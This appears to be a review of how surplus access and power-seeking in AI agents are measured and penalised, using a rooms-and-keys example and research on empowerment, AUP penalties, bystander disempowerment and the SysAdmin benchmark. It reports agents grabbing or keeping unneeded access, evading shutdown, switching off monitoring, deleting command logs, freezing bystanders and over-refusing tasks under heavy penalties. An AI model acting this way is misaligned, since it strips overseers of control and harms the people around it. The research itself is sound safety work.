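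Checking what agents keep, as well as what they take, can change which one appears to have more surplus access. Suppose agents can leave the rooms and return their keys. One agent takes the master key for a task in room E and returns it afterwards. Another takes the pass for a task in room A and keeps it indefinitely. Neither has surplus access during its task. Afterwards, the first has none and the second has 1 bit, even though the first agent's key was far more powerful. Azarm and colleagues give a realistic version in which an agent configuring remote login to a server also adds its own key to the administrator's account.

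Returning access doesn't always undo its effects. An agent can copy a key before returning it, or remember a password from a file it can no longer open. The extension omits these effects by design, because *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* defines power by what an agent can change and does not include confidentiality. Keeping access is also weak evidence of a motive, since the agent may have had no instruction to return it.

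### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Perhaps a supervisor could work out what the agent is pursuing and compare that with the task. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for this, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

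To calculate it for a proposed goal:

1. For each level of success at the goal, find the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible.
2. Choose the one that best predicts the agent's actual decisions.
3. Measure how much better it predicts them than random guessing does.

In the paper's first example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the goal of getting cheese predicts its choice perfectly, and the score is 1 bit. If it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the score is 0.28 bits. If it moves at random, the score is 0.

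We can apply this to the choice at the desk, assuming the agent then goes to room A if its key opens that room. One proposed goal is to be in room A, and another is to have as much empowerment as possible.

| Proposed goal | Agent that takes the pass | Agent that takes the master key |
|---|---|---|
| Be in room A | 0.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Have high empowerment | 0.05 bits | 1.58 bits |

The goal of being in room A rules out taking no key but doesn't favour either of the other choices, so it predicts each with probability one half. The score is therefore the same whether or not an agent has surplus access. Comparing the rows is more useful, because the task better explains the first agent's choice and an interest in options better explains the second's.

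But taking the master key scores the same 1.58 bits whether the proposed goal is high empowerment or being in room E. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decision can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate result, the decision appears at least as directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final outcome. They call the intermediate result a *pseudo-terminal goal*. Here, the agent's choice at the desk affects where it ends up only through the key it holds, so we can't tell from that choice whether the agent wants the key for its own sake or needs it to enter room E.

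The ambiguity arises when the agent seeks the same intermediate result in every situation we observe. Changing the task can remove the ambiguity if the agent's key also changes. MacDermott and colleagues similarly recommend including the instruction as a variable when an agent's goal depends on it.

Easy tasks also give less evidence. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal in a small gridworld from one square to four, the score of an optimal policy fell because more policies did well by chance. Their method also requires running different policies in the environment, so an archive of transcripts would not be enough.

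A more basic objection is that surplus has to be measured against the assigned task, not the inferred goal. Suppose a supervisor sends an agent to room A, but the agent wants to be in room E. The agent needs the master key for its own goal, so relative to that goal it has no surplus. If the supervisor calculated surplus from the goal that best explains the agent's behaviour, they would find none in any agent whose unwanted goal required the extra access. Goal inference can still help explain why an agent has a surplus.

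### Cases where the minimum is unclear

Suppose first that the desk has run out of passes, so every successful policy takes the master key and the surplus is 0. Changing the task can still show whether the agent takes the key out of need, because an agent that also takes it for a task in the lobby doesn't. Goal inference can't distinguish the goal of room A from the goal of high empowerment using the task in room A alone. The only choices are the master key and no key, so taking the master key scores 1 bit under either goal.

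A surplus of 0 is the right result for the agent, but it can hide a badly designed set of permissions. The building's owner could have passes made for room A. If we compare the master key with such a pass, instead of with what was on the desk, the difference is again 2 bits. These 2 bits measure how much the owner could improve the system, and the agent isn't responsible for them.

An unreliable pass makes the success standard important. Suppose the pass works nine times in ten and the master key always works.

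| Required success rate | Attempts allowed with the pass | Least sufficient empowerment | Surplus with the master key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.76 bits | 2.24 bits |
| 95% | 1 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| 95% | 2 | 0.96 bits | 2.04 bits |

If the agent has one attempt and must succeed 95 percent of the time, it needs the master key. With two independent attempts, the pass works 99 percent of the time and the master key is surplus again. An agent that gives up after one failure has therefore not shown that it needs more access. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) define a choice as over-privileged if a less privileged tool is sufficient and the agent has not yet ruled it out. Under this definition, a temporary connection error doesn't rule a tool out. They also acknowledge that choosing more privilege may be rational when the less privileged tools can't do the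 task.

Random choices also complicate the measurement. An agent with one attempt could toss a coin and take the pass on heads and the master key on tails. It would succeed 95 percent of the time with an average of 1.88 bits, so by comparison an agent that always takes the master key has a surplus of 1.12 bits. If the standard has to apply to every run, not just to the average, the supervisor should exclude such mixtures when calculating the minimum.

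Next, suppose the pass works perfectly, but its holder must wait one step in the lobby while somebody activates it. The master key avoids this wait. With γ = 0.9, the best total reward is 9 with the master key and 8.1 with the pass. The pass therefore meets a standard that requires 90 percent of the best possible reward, but not one that requires 95 percent. If the standard requires only reaching room A, the pass is sufficient even though it takes one step longer.

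Someone has to decide how much extra access a saved step is worth. Tu and Tu set this trade-off in training by penalizing excess authority with a weight of 0.20 and long or repetitive action sequences with a weight of 0.05. A supervisor could test whether an agent takes the master key for speed by putting the delay on the master key instead. An agent in a hurry would switch to the pass, but one that wanted more options might still take the master key.

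An agent that expects further tasks is harder to judge. One example is the earlier agent that takes its key before it learns its task. If it can't return to the desk, it succeeds with the pass only 80 percent of the time. Any standard above that requires the master key or, at some standards, another key that opens several rooms, if the desk has one. If the agent can exchange keys later, the least sufficient policy is to hold the pass until a task requires more, so the master key is surplus while the task is in room A.

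The other tests are unreliable here too. An agent that expects tasks throughout the building has reason to take the master key whatever its first task is, and to keep it afterwards. An agent that simply liked having options would do the same. The supervisor has to say which tasks count. *SkillScope* reports that the US standards agency NIST refers to the minimum necessary for "assigned tasks", in the plural. That would cover a queue the agent has been given, as in SysAdmin, but not a task the agent imagines it might receive.

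Some tasks have no minimum amount of access that is enough. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that an agent whose only aim is to calculate digits of π would have instrumental reasons to acquire unlimited physical resources. A task to make as much money as possible can also lack a minimum. Suppose an agent that trades through n accounts earns 100 × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ). It earns 50 with one account, 75 with two, 87.5 with three and 93.75 with four. Each extra account increases its earnings, so no number of accounts is enough. If the supervisor asks for 90 instead, four accounts are necessary and a fifth is surplus.

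Costs can give an agent a reason to stop acquiring resources even without a target. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a resource's value depends on what it costs to obtain and use. If each account costs 1 to run, the agent should stop at six, because a seventh would bring in only 0.78. But this limit comes from costs to the agent's objective rather than the supervisor's reasons for limiting access, so it would disappear if accounts became free.

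The other tests also fail when a money-making task has no limit. The task never ends, so no one can check afterward what the agent has kept. Every acquisition that brings in money is useful for the task, so the agent can keep acquiring without limit and still acquire only what is useful. The supervisor can set a target for the money or limit the accounts, but either change alters the assignment.

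### Wanting options for their own sake

In the examples so far, the agent mostly had a further use for its keys or was indifferent between them. An agent could also value options for their own sake. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can arise this way as well as from pursuing reward. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over all computable environments, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns partly by predicting its own actions.

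Their example is a choice between a region where the agent has many possible actions and one where it has few, with the same short-term reward in both. An agent that maximizes only that reward is indifferent, while an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the first region. The agent faces the same kind of choice between the pass and the master key when the task is in room A. With γ = 0.9, both keys lead to a reward of 9. If we add a bonus of b for each bit of empowerment in the lobby, the total is 9 + b for the pass and 9 + 3b for the master key. The agent then takes the master key for any positive b, and would give up as much as 2b in reward to get it.

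However, Hayashi and Takahashi explain the preference for the region with more control by its potential for discovering valuable future strategies. This reason is instrumental, like the one Kreps's traveller has for packing for uncertain weather. To separate the two motives, we would have to make the task in room A the agent's last and put a small price on a master key that expires afterwards. An agent that understood these conditions and cared only about its task would take the pass. An agent that understood them and still bought the master key would have some other reason to want the options.

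Hayashi and Takahashi also offer a mathematical argument that a universal agent maximises empowerment. They use an approximation called variational empowerment, which has two parts:

variational empowerment = information between actions and future − gap between the current and optimal policies

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to 0, and they conclude that its empowerment is at a maximum. But closing the gap only raises the total to the level of the first part. If we take the first part to be the agent's potential empowerment in the lobby, it is 1 bit with the pass and 3 bits with the master key. An agent can close the gap with either one, so the argument doesn't show that it would choose the master key.

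They add that maximising reward often requires states in which the agent has more control, which is also an instrumental claim. Their results are theoretical and assume unlimited computing resources. Ji and colleagues' gridworld agent is a clearer example of seeking options for their own sake. It fetched a key only for the options it provided, but its designers gave it that motive by rewarding it only for empowerment.

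The formula gives both kinds of agent the same 2 bits of surplus if they take the master key for a task in room A, but they are likely to act differently afterwards. The instrumental agent has no reason to take the master key if it has a reliable pass or a credible assurance that no further tasks will come. Neither would satisfy an agent that values the options themselves, so the supervisor would have to withhold the key, penalize taking it or change how the agent is trained.

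### Needed access that is forbidden or dangerous

An agent can have a surplus of 0 and still take something it wasn't allowed to take. Suppose the desk has no passes and the only master key is in a drawer marked "staff only". The agent can't do its task without that key, so its surplus is 0 even if it breaks open the drawer. The agent should instead report the problem or ask for permission. Tu and Tu make this distinction when they describe authority that "the user did not grant or the task does not need". In some of their tasks, the agent must pass the matter to a human and earns reward for doing so correctly.

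Permission therefore needs its own limit. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, each agent has an envelope, the most access it may hold unless the owner changes the policy. When a task needs more than the envelope allows, the owner has to decide whether the task is worth the extra access.

Conversely, an agent may have permission for things it doesn't need. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests the software defences that decide which of an agent's actions to allow. It sorts calls into those the task can't do without, those the task is entitled to make but doesn't need, and all others, which count as excess. Blocking a necessary call breaks the task, while blocking one that is entitled but unneeded is recorded separately as over-restriction.

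In one example from Sharma and colleagues, an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing order for rent from 1,100 to 1,200. Checking the account balance is harmless, but it counts as excess because the task never uses it. Redirecting another payment to a stranger's account is also excess. Because counting the two equally would be misleading, Sharma and colleagues weight excess calls by whether their effects can be reversed and how far they reach. The balance check has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment to a third party has a weight of 27. A count of rooms or bits has no such weights, so the formula would count surplus access to a broom cupboard the same as surplus access to a vault.

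Some of the danger in this task comes from access that the agent needs. It has to read the notice, and an attacker can plant instructions there. It also needs the tool that updates standing orders, which can redirect a payment to the attacker. A permission that covered only the rent order would remove the second danger but not the first. Sharma and colleagues give every required call a weight of 0, however much damage it could do, because they are measuring excess access rather than total risk. In the building example, if the vault is in room A, an agent with the pass can empty the vault even though it has no surplus access.

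## Penalties for changing what can be reached

A supervisor can look for surplus access after an agent has gained it, or designers can add a penalty for it to the agent's objective. Researchers first developed the best-known penalties of this kind to prevent accidents. An agent carrying a box across a room may break a vase if its reward doesn't depend on the vase. No designer can list everything an agent should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty based on how the agent's actions change what it can reach or achieve.

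### Charging for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built such a penalty from two parts: a baseline state s′ and a measure d of how far the current state s departs from it. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. An older measure considers only how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead averages the losses over all N states x:

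d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here R(s; x), the reachability of x from s, is the highest expected value of γ^(number of steps to x) that any policy achieves. With γ = 1, it is the highest probability of ever reaching x.

Suppose an agent in the lobby swaps its pass for room A for a pass for room D. It can no longer reach one of the eight places, so the penalty, counted by place without discounting, is 1/8. Its empowerment stays at 1 bit. Krakovna and colleagues cite this kind of swap as a reason not to penalise falls in empowerment instead, because an agent could destroy one option, gain another and incur no penalty.

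Relative reachability protects existing options but does not limit acquisition, because its formula ignores gains. Compared with having no key, neither the pass nor the master key puts any place out of reach, so both receive a penalty of 0.

### Charging for gains as well

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, which charges for changes in either direction. They assumed that designers may specify the wrong reward and want to correct it later, so the agent should stay able to pursue the right one. Nobody knows yet what that is, so the designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best discounted total the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

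R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The denominator adjusts for the size of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because of how an agent might respond to shutdown. Designers don't mind if an agent becomes better at pursuing the right goal, but an agent that expects its operators to switch it off can improve its prospects on nearly every goal by hiding from them. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding. A penalty on changes in both directions heavily penalizes the agent for avoiding shutdown, and also for shutting itself down. The drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, is that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

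### The price of a key

To apply AUP to the desk, we treat the choice of key as a single step without discounting. There are seven auxiliary goals, one for being in each room, and each is worth 1 if the agent's key opens that room and 0 otherwise. The task of being in room A also pays 1, and doing nothing means leaving with no key. The original denominator would be 0, because an agent with no key can't achieve any of the seven goals. A later version, from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, divides by the number of auxiliary goals instead. It gives these scores:

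- No key changes nothing and doesn't achieve the task, so it scores 0.
- The pass changes one auxiliary value in seven, so it scores 1 − λ/7.
- The master key changes all seven, so it scores 1 − λ.

The pass therefore scores higher than the master key for any λ above 0, and no one has to specify how much access the task needs. But if the desk has run out of passes, the agent must either take the master key and score 1 − λ or refuse the task and score 0, so it refuses once λ exceeds 1.

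| λ | Score with the pass | Score with the master key | Choice if the desk has both | Choice if it has only the master key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.5 | Pass | Master key |
| 2 | 0.71 | −1 | Pass | No key |
| 8 | −0.14 | −7 | No key | No key |

Entering room A would add λ/7 to the penalty with either key, since an agent that stays in the lobby gives up the room. This wouldn't change which key scores higher, but the agent would refuse the pass once λ exceeded 3.5 instead of 7, and would refuse a necessary master key once λ exceeded 7/8 instead of 1.

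When the desk had no passes, the master key's surplus over the minimum sufficient access was 0. AUP's penalty for the key is λ whether or not the agent has an alternative. The penalty favours a smaller gain when the agent has a choice, but it does not identify when a large gain is necessary.

The agent takes extra access whenever it raises the expected task reward by more than it raises the penalty, which is weighted by λ. Suppose the pass works nine times in ten and the master key always works. The pass then scores 0.9 − 0.13λ, so the agent takes the master key if λ is below about 0.115, even if its supervisor considers 90 percent good enough. The effect of a given λ also depends on the size of the task reward. If the reward for being in room A were 10, the agent would take a necessary master key at any λ below 10.

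The penalties also depend on the choice of denominator. If we add the lobby as an eighth auxiliary goal, the original denominator becomes 1, and the penalty is λ for the pass and 7λ for the master key. An agent would then refuse a necessary master key once λ exceeded 1/7.

Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. In the building, this would find the least sufficient access. With the average over seven goals, the agent takes the pass once λ falls below 7, long before the master key becomes worthwhile. If the desk has no passes, the agent takes the master key once λ falls below 1. However, the designers would have to repeat the search for each task and be able to tell when the agent had succeeded.

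When an action only adds options, the averaged penalty is λ times the action's advantage in POWER over doing nothing, with each room equally likely to be the goal. This equality fails when an action also removes options. Swapping a room A pass for a room D pass leaves POWER unchanged, but the AUP penalty is 2λ/7 because gains and losses don't cancel.

### Choosing what to compare with

Both penalties depend on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

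| Baseline | The current state is compared with | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state in which the agent began | Stopping changes that other people cause |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own achievements |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leaving delayed damage to happen |

A sushi restaurant example illustrates the starting-state problem. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. The agent can then no longer reach any state that contains the dish, so an agent that wants to preserve its starting options has a reason to take the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline removes that reason, because the customer would also have eaten the dish if the agent had done nothing.

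But the inaction baseline fails when the task is to prevent something. In another example, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt. If the agent never acted, the belt would carry the vase to its destruction, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once, which removes this incentive.

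The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the baseline doesn't count the breakage as the agent's effect when the vase lands. Designers can deal with this by simulating two cases for each action, one where the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one where it does nothing from the start, and comparing the results.

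Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found that even these simulations miss some cases. For example, an agent must open the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They therefore recommend comparing with inaction from the start, and using the task reward to prevent an agent from undoing its achievements. For the vase on the belt, designers could reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact.

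The choice of baseline also affects whether an agent gives up its keys. Suppose the agent can leave the rooms and return the master key, but can't get it again. With the inaction baseline, AUP applies a penalty of λ at every step on which the agent holds the key, so the agent has a reason to return it after the task. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of λ when it takes the key and none for keeping it. Returning the key would change all seven auxiliary values and add another penalty of λ. A stepwise penalty on both increases and decreases can therefore encourage an agent to keep access it no longer needs.

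An agent that does nothing can still end up with broad access. If the desk gives a master key to anyone who doesn't make a choice, taking the master key carries no penalty, while taking the pass carries a penalty of 6λ/7. A software agent that starts with administrator rights is in a similar position. Doing nothing may also be unsafe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where inaction leads to a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the baseline already includes a worse outcome.

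*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent's performance against that of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Handing the decision to a human could also be the default for a penalty, though the penalty for each key would then depend on which key the human would choose.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 paper derives its method from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards. Its basic version pays a bonus for being able to do possible future tasks:

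bonus = β × D × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ^(number of steps to its goal). D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, which treats γ as the chance that the current task continues.

On its own, this bonus rewards surplus access. If the future task is equally likely to be in any of the seven rooms, the undiscounted bonus after the choice is 0 with no key, β/7 with the pass and β with the master key. An agent with a task in room A would take the master key for the larger bonus. It would also take the sushi from the customer, in case a future task needed it.

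Krakovna and colleagues correct this by imagining a second agent that has followed the baseline. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that both agents could do it. In a world without chance, Vᵢ(s) becomes

min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

They prove that, in such a world, an agent with no current task can't do better than follow the baseline. The incentives also match those of relative reachability with the same baseline. In the building, the second agent has no key and can't enter any room, so both keys earn a bonus of 0. The correction removes the reward for surplus access but doesn't discourage the agent from acquiring it.

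The proof doesn't cover environments with random events. If a visitor knocks over a vase on one visit in ten, the agent should let that happen, but shouldn't break the vase itself on the other nine visits. To do this, it would need to know whether the visitor was going to knock the vase over on a given visit, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to supply that information outside a simulation.

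Turner later used a game to describe side effects, in which a person tells the agent its objective only after a delay. Until then, the agent does best by maximising its expected performance over the plausible objectives. This explains well why an agent shouldn't break vases, but an agent playing the game at the desk would take a free master key because it might help with the objective it is later given, just as Kreps's traveller packs for uncertain weather.

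### Experiments in small worlds

The early experiments used simple reinforcement learning agents on grids. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues designed or borrowed five levels, each testing for one unwanted behaviour. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in four of the levels and for rescuing a vase in the other. The performance score deducted 2 for the unwanted behaviour, but the agent never saw that deduction. The main agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level, and AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals with λ = 0.67.

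| Method | Keeps a crate out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Leaves the rescued vase off the belt | Doesn't block a moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
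| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

AUP passed the off-switch level and the version that penalized only losses failed it, which supports penalizing gains too. AUP's advantage over relative reachability seems to come more from these design choices than from its random goals, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels with the same choices. A model-free version of AUP failed the off-switch level because it compared only one step ahead.

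Five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate. But when λ exceeded 1, the agent never finished a level by reaching the goal square. Ending the level made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so finishing scored 1 − λ, the same as taking a necessary master key. The agent in the grid refused to finish because that would remove all its options, while the agent at the desk refuses the key because it would add options.

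Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task method in the sushi restaurant and in several puzzles where the agent could push boxes into places from which it couldn't recover them. An exact calculation with a baseline avoided all interference and side effects wherever it was feasible, but it ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, which had three boxes. On that puzzle, an agent using a neural network to approximate the bonus averaged 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus. In the restaurant, adding the baseline reduced the network-based agent's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per run.

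SafeLife, a harder test, is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that had no effect on its reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. This number was the only auxiliary reward, because random goals over billions of states would have been too hard to learn. The agent spent a further million steps learning to predict how much of this reward each action could lead to, then trained on its task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

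| SafeLife task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without a penalty | Effect on task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Creating cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Creating cells, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These reductions are substantial for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, although the researchers mostly tested the agents on the eight levels used for training. Agents given a simpler penalty for any change from the starting state disturbed fewer green cells in two of the static tasks, but they earned less reward and usually earned none when new cells appeared at random. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why one auxiliary goal worked well and four or eight worked poorly. With λ = 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher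 values it stopped moving.

All these experiments measured damage, except for the off-switch level. None offered an agent both narrow and broad access to the same thing, so the advantage of the pass over the master key has been calculated but not tested.

### Work since 2025

More recent papers adapt parts of these methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects, so gaining access again carries no penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but calibrates the strength of the penalty during use instead of fixing λ. That could help set the right penalty for gaining access, if the calibration signal reflects what the task needs.

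*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes harm instead of lost options. It subtracts β times the rate at which an action does harm compared with a reference action. Its example is surgery that leaves an early-stage patient worse off than a less invasive treatment would. For language model agents, developers have also put restrictions outside the objective. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions Progent, which grants each tool call the least privilege it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. A large enough task reward can outweigh a penalty but not a block of this kind.

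### Whose options count

The auxiliary values in AUP describe what the agent itself can achieve, and *Be Considerate* (2021) makes the same point about the future-task bonus. An agent may therefore preserve its own options while removing someone else's. Suppose the desk has one pass and one master key, and a cleaner arrives after the agent. The cleaner can open seven rooms if the agent takes the pass and leaves the master key, but only room A if the agent takes the master key. AUP penalizes the agent by λ for taking the master key, and the penalty is the same if the desk has a second master key and the cleaner loses nothing.

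*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) addresses this gap by limiting how much an AI system may harm the person it cares for. This limit takes priority over the system's own objective, so the system can choose freely only among actions that stay within the limit.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured the problem directly. An assistant helps a user while a bystander pursues goals of their own in the same place. The bystander's loss is

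total empowerment with a reference assistant − total empowerment with the trained assistant

Both totals are discounted sums of the bystander's effective empowerment over a run, with a horizon of three steps. The reference assistant acts at random.

Yang and colleagues ran the experiments on 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, after which a new goal appeared. One kind of assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other learned to help with the user's inferred goal. Neither objective included the bystander's empowerment. The researchers gave the assistants four levels of ability and generated 100 layouts for each.

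| What the assistant can do | Layouts where the bystander loses: assistant maximises user's empowerment | Layouts where the bystander loses: assistant helps with inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The 96 percent rate is clear evidence of harm. The rates near 50 percent are harder to interpret, because the definition counts any loss, however small. If training made no difference to the bystander, noise alone could produce a loss in about half the layouts. The two lowest rates mean the bystander usually did at least as well as with a random assistant.

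The objective made a significant difference only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant helping with an inferred goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

In other layouts, an assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, or arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. In one, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant did not move the box. This counts as a loss because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved it. If the baseline were an assistant that does nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing, so whether a failure to help counts as disempowerment depends on the baseline.

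### Reachable but out of one's control

A bystander can lose control without any state becoming unreachable. Suppose a bystander with a master key can always reach any of a building's eight places in one step. An assistant then takes over the doors and moves the bystander through all eight in a fixed order, whatever the bystander tries to do. The bystander will still reach every place eventually, so undiscounted relative reachability records no loss. But their empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0, because nothing they do affects where they will be.

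Yang and colleagues argue on these grounds that reachability measures would miss an assistant that weakens a bystander's influence but leaves the same states accessible. That claim is too strong for discounted reachability, which would fall because the bystander has to wait longer to reach most places. But the fall would measure the delay rather than the loss of influence, and it would be small if the rotation were quick enough.

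Their experiments test the distinction only in part. They estimate empowerment by fixing the bystander's first move while all the other agents move at random, then having everyone move at random for the remaining steps. The estimate can reflect obstacles the trained assistant has created, but not how that assistant would respond to the bystander's next move. An assistant that always intervened at the last moment could therefore look less harmful than it was.

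As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 further layouts. In 106 of these, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. They weighted the two people equally for simplicity and know of no correct way to divide priority between them. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each bystander could take, which Yang and colleagues consider potentially unrealistic.

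## Tests for surplus access in language model agents

A penalty like AUP requires an estimate of how well an agent could achieve each auxiliary goal, which is difficult to make when the agent is a language model that can type any command into a computer. Researchers mostly score these agents' actions instead, as EELMA does, but to identify surplus access they also have to decide what access each task needs.

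### Power as a running total

MACHIAVELLI (2023), a benchmark from Pan and colleagues, measured power without making that decision. It consists of text-based games in which the agent reads a scene, picks an action from a menu, and earns reward for achieving goals in the story. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the benchmark defines power as an agent's ability to influence the state of the world. It labels scenes for physical energy in watts, money, influence on others' well-being and social influence. The score adds these up over a playthrough and averages the totals:

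power = average over playthroughs of Σ (watts + money + well-being + social influence), where the sum is over the scenes

Azarm and colleagues credit Pan and colleagues with the definition they use in SysAdmin, which covers only what exceeds the needs of the task. But Pan and colleagues' formula does not subtract what the goal required, so an agent that has to make a fortune to win the game scores the same as one that makes a fortune while pursuing a goal that needs no money. Adding the four quantities also requires weighting them against each other, for example watts against social standing, as in a diversity measure.

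*AI Deception* (2023) reports that reinforcement learning agents trained without ethical restrictions were the best at achieving their goals in these games and also behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 showed a similar trade-off. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't show how much of the power agents gained they needed to win.

### A system administrator in a sandbox

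SysAdmin puts a model in charge of a sandboxed Linux machine, isolated from real systems. The model types commands and records its reasoning, working under the principle of least privilege. Azarm and colleagues planned to define the minimum resources and permissions for each task and flag the model only when it exceeded them. For example, one task asks for a new user account that can only read a folder of logs. A model exceeds the minimum if it creates the account and also gives itself full administrator rights without a password.

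Each run consisted of ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks and whether its work had passed automated tests. The instructions contained a threat to terminate the model if its pass rate was below 70 percent at the end, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both, or neither. Azarm and colleagues ran seven models ten times in each of these four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

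Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the logs and looked for actions the task didn't strictly require. It scored them in five categories:

| Category | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Environment modification | Rewriting settings to switch off monitoring | 2.38% |
| Resource acquisition | Taking computing time from other programs | 0.87% |
| Self-preservation | Creating a way to keep running after shutdown | 0.34% |
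| Increased autonomy | Gaining administrator rights without needing them | 0.27% |
| Strategic concealment | Deleting the record of past commands | 0.25% |

The judge sometimes gave partial scores, so these averages aren't shares of tasks. It flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, or 1.82 percent, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The rate was 2.00 percent with neither message, 1.00 percent with the threat alone, and 2.14 percent with the warning, whether or not the threat was included. Flagged tasks fell from 14 with neither message to 7 with the threat alone, a difference that could easily be chance. We would expect the threat to raise the rate if models sought power mainly to survive.

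Azarm and colleagues used the reviewers' decisions to correct the rate for each model:

| Model | Tasks flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0% | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 1.3% | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.8% | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

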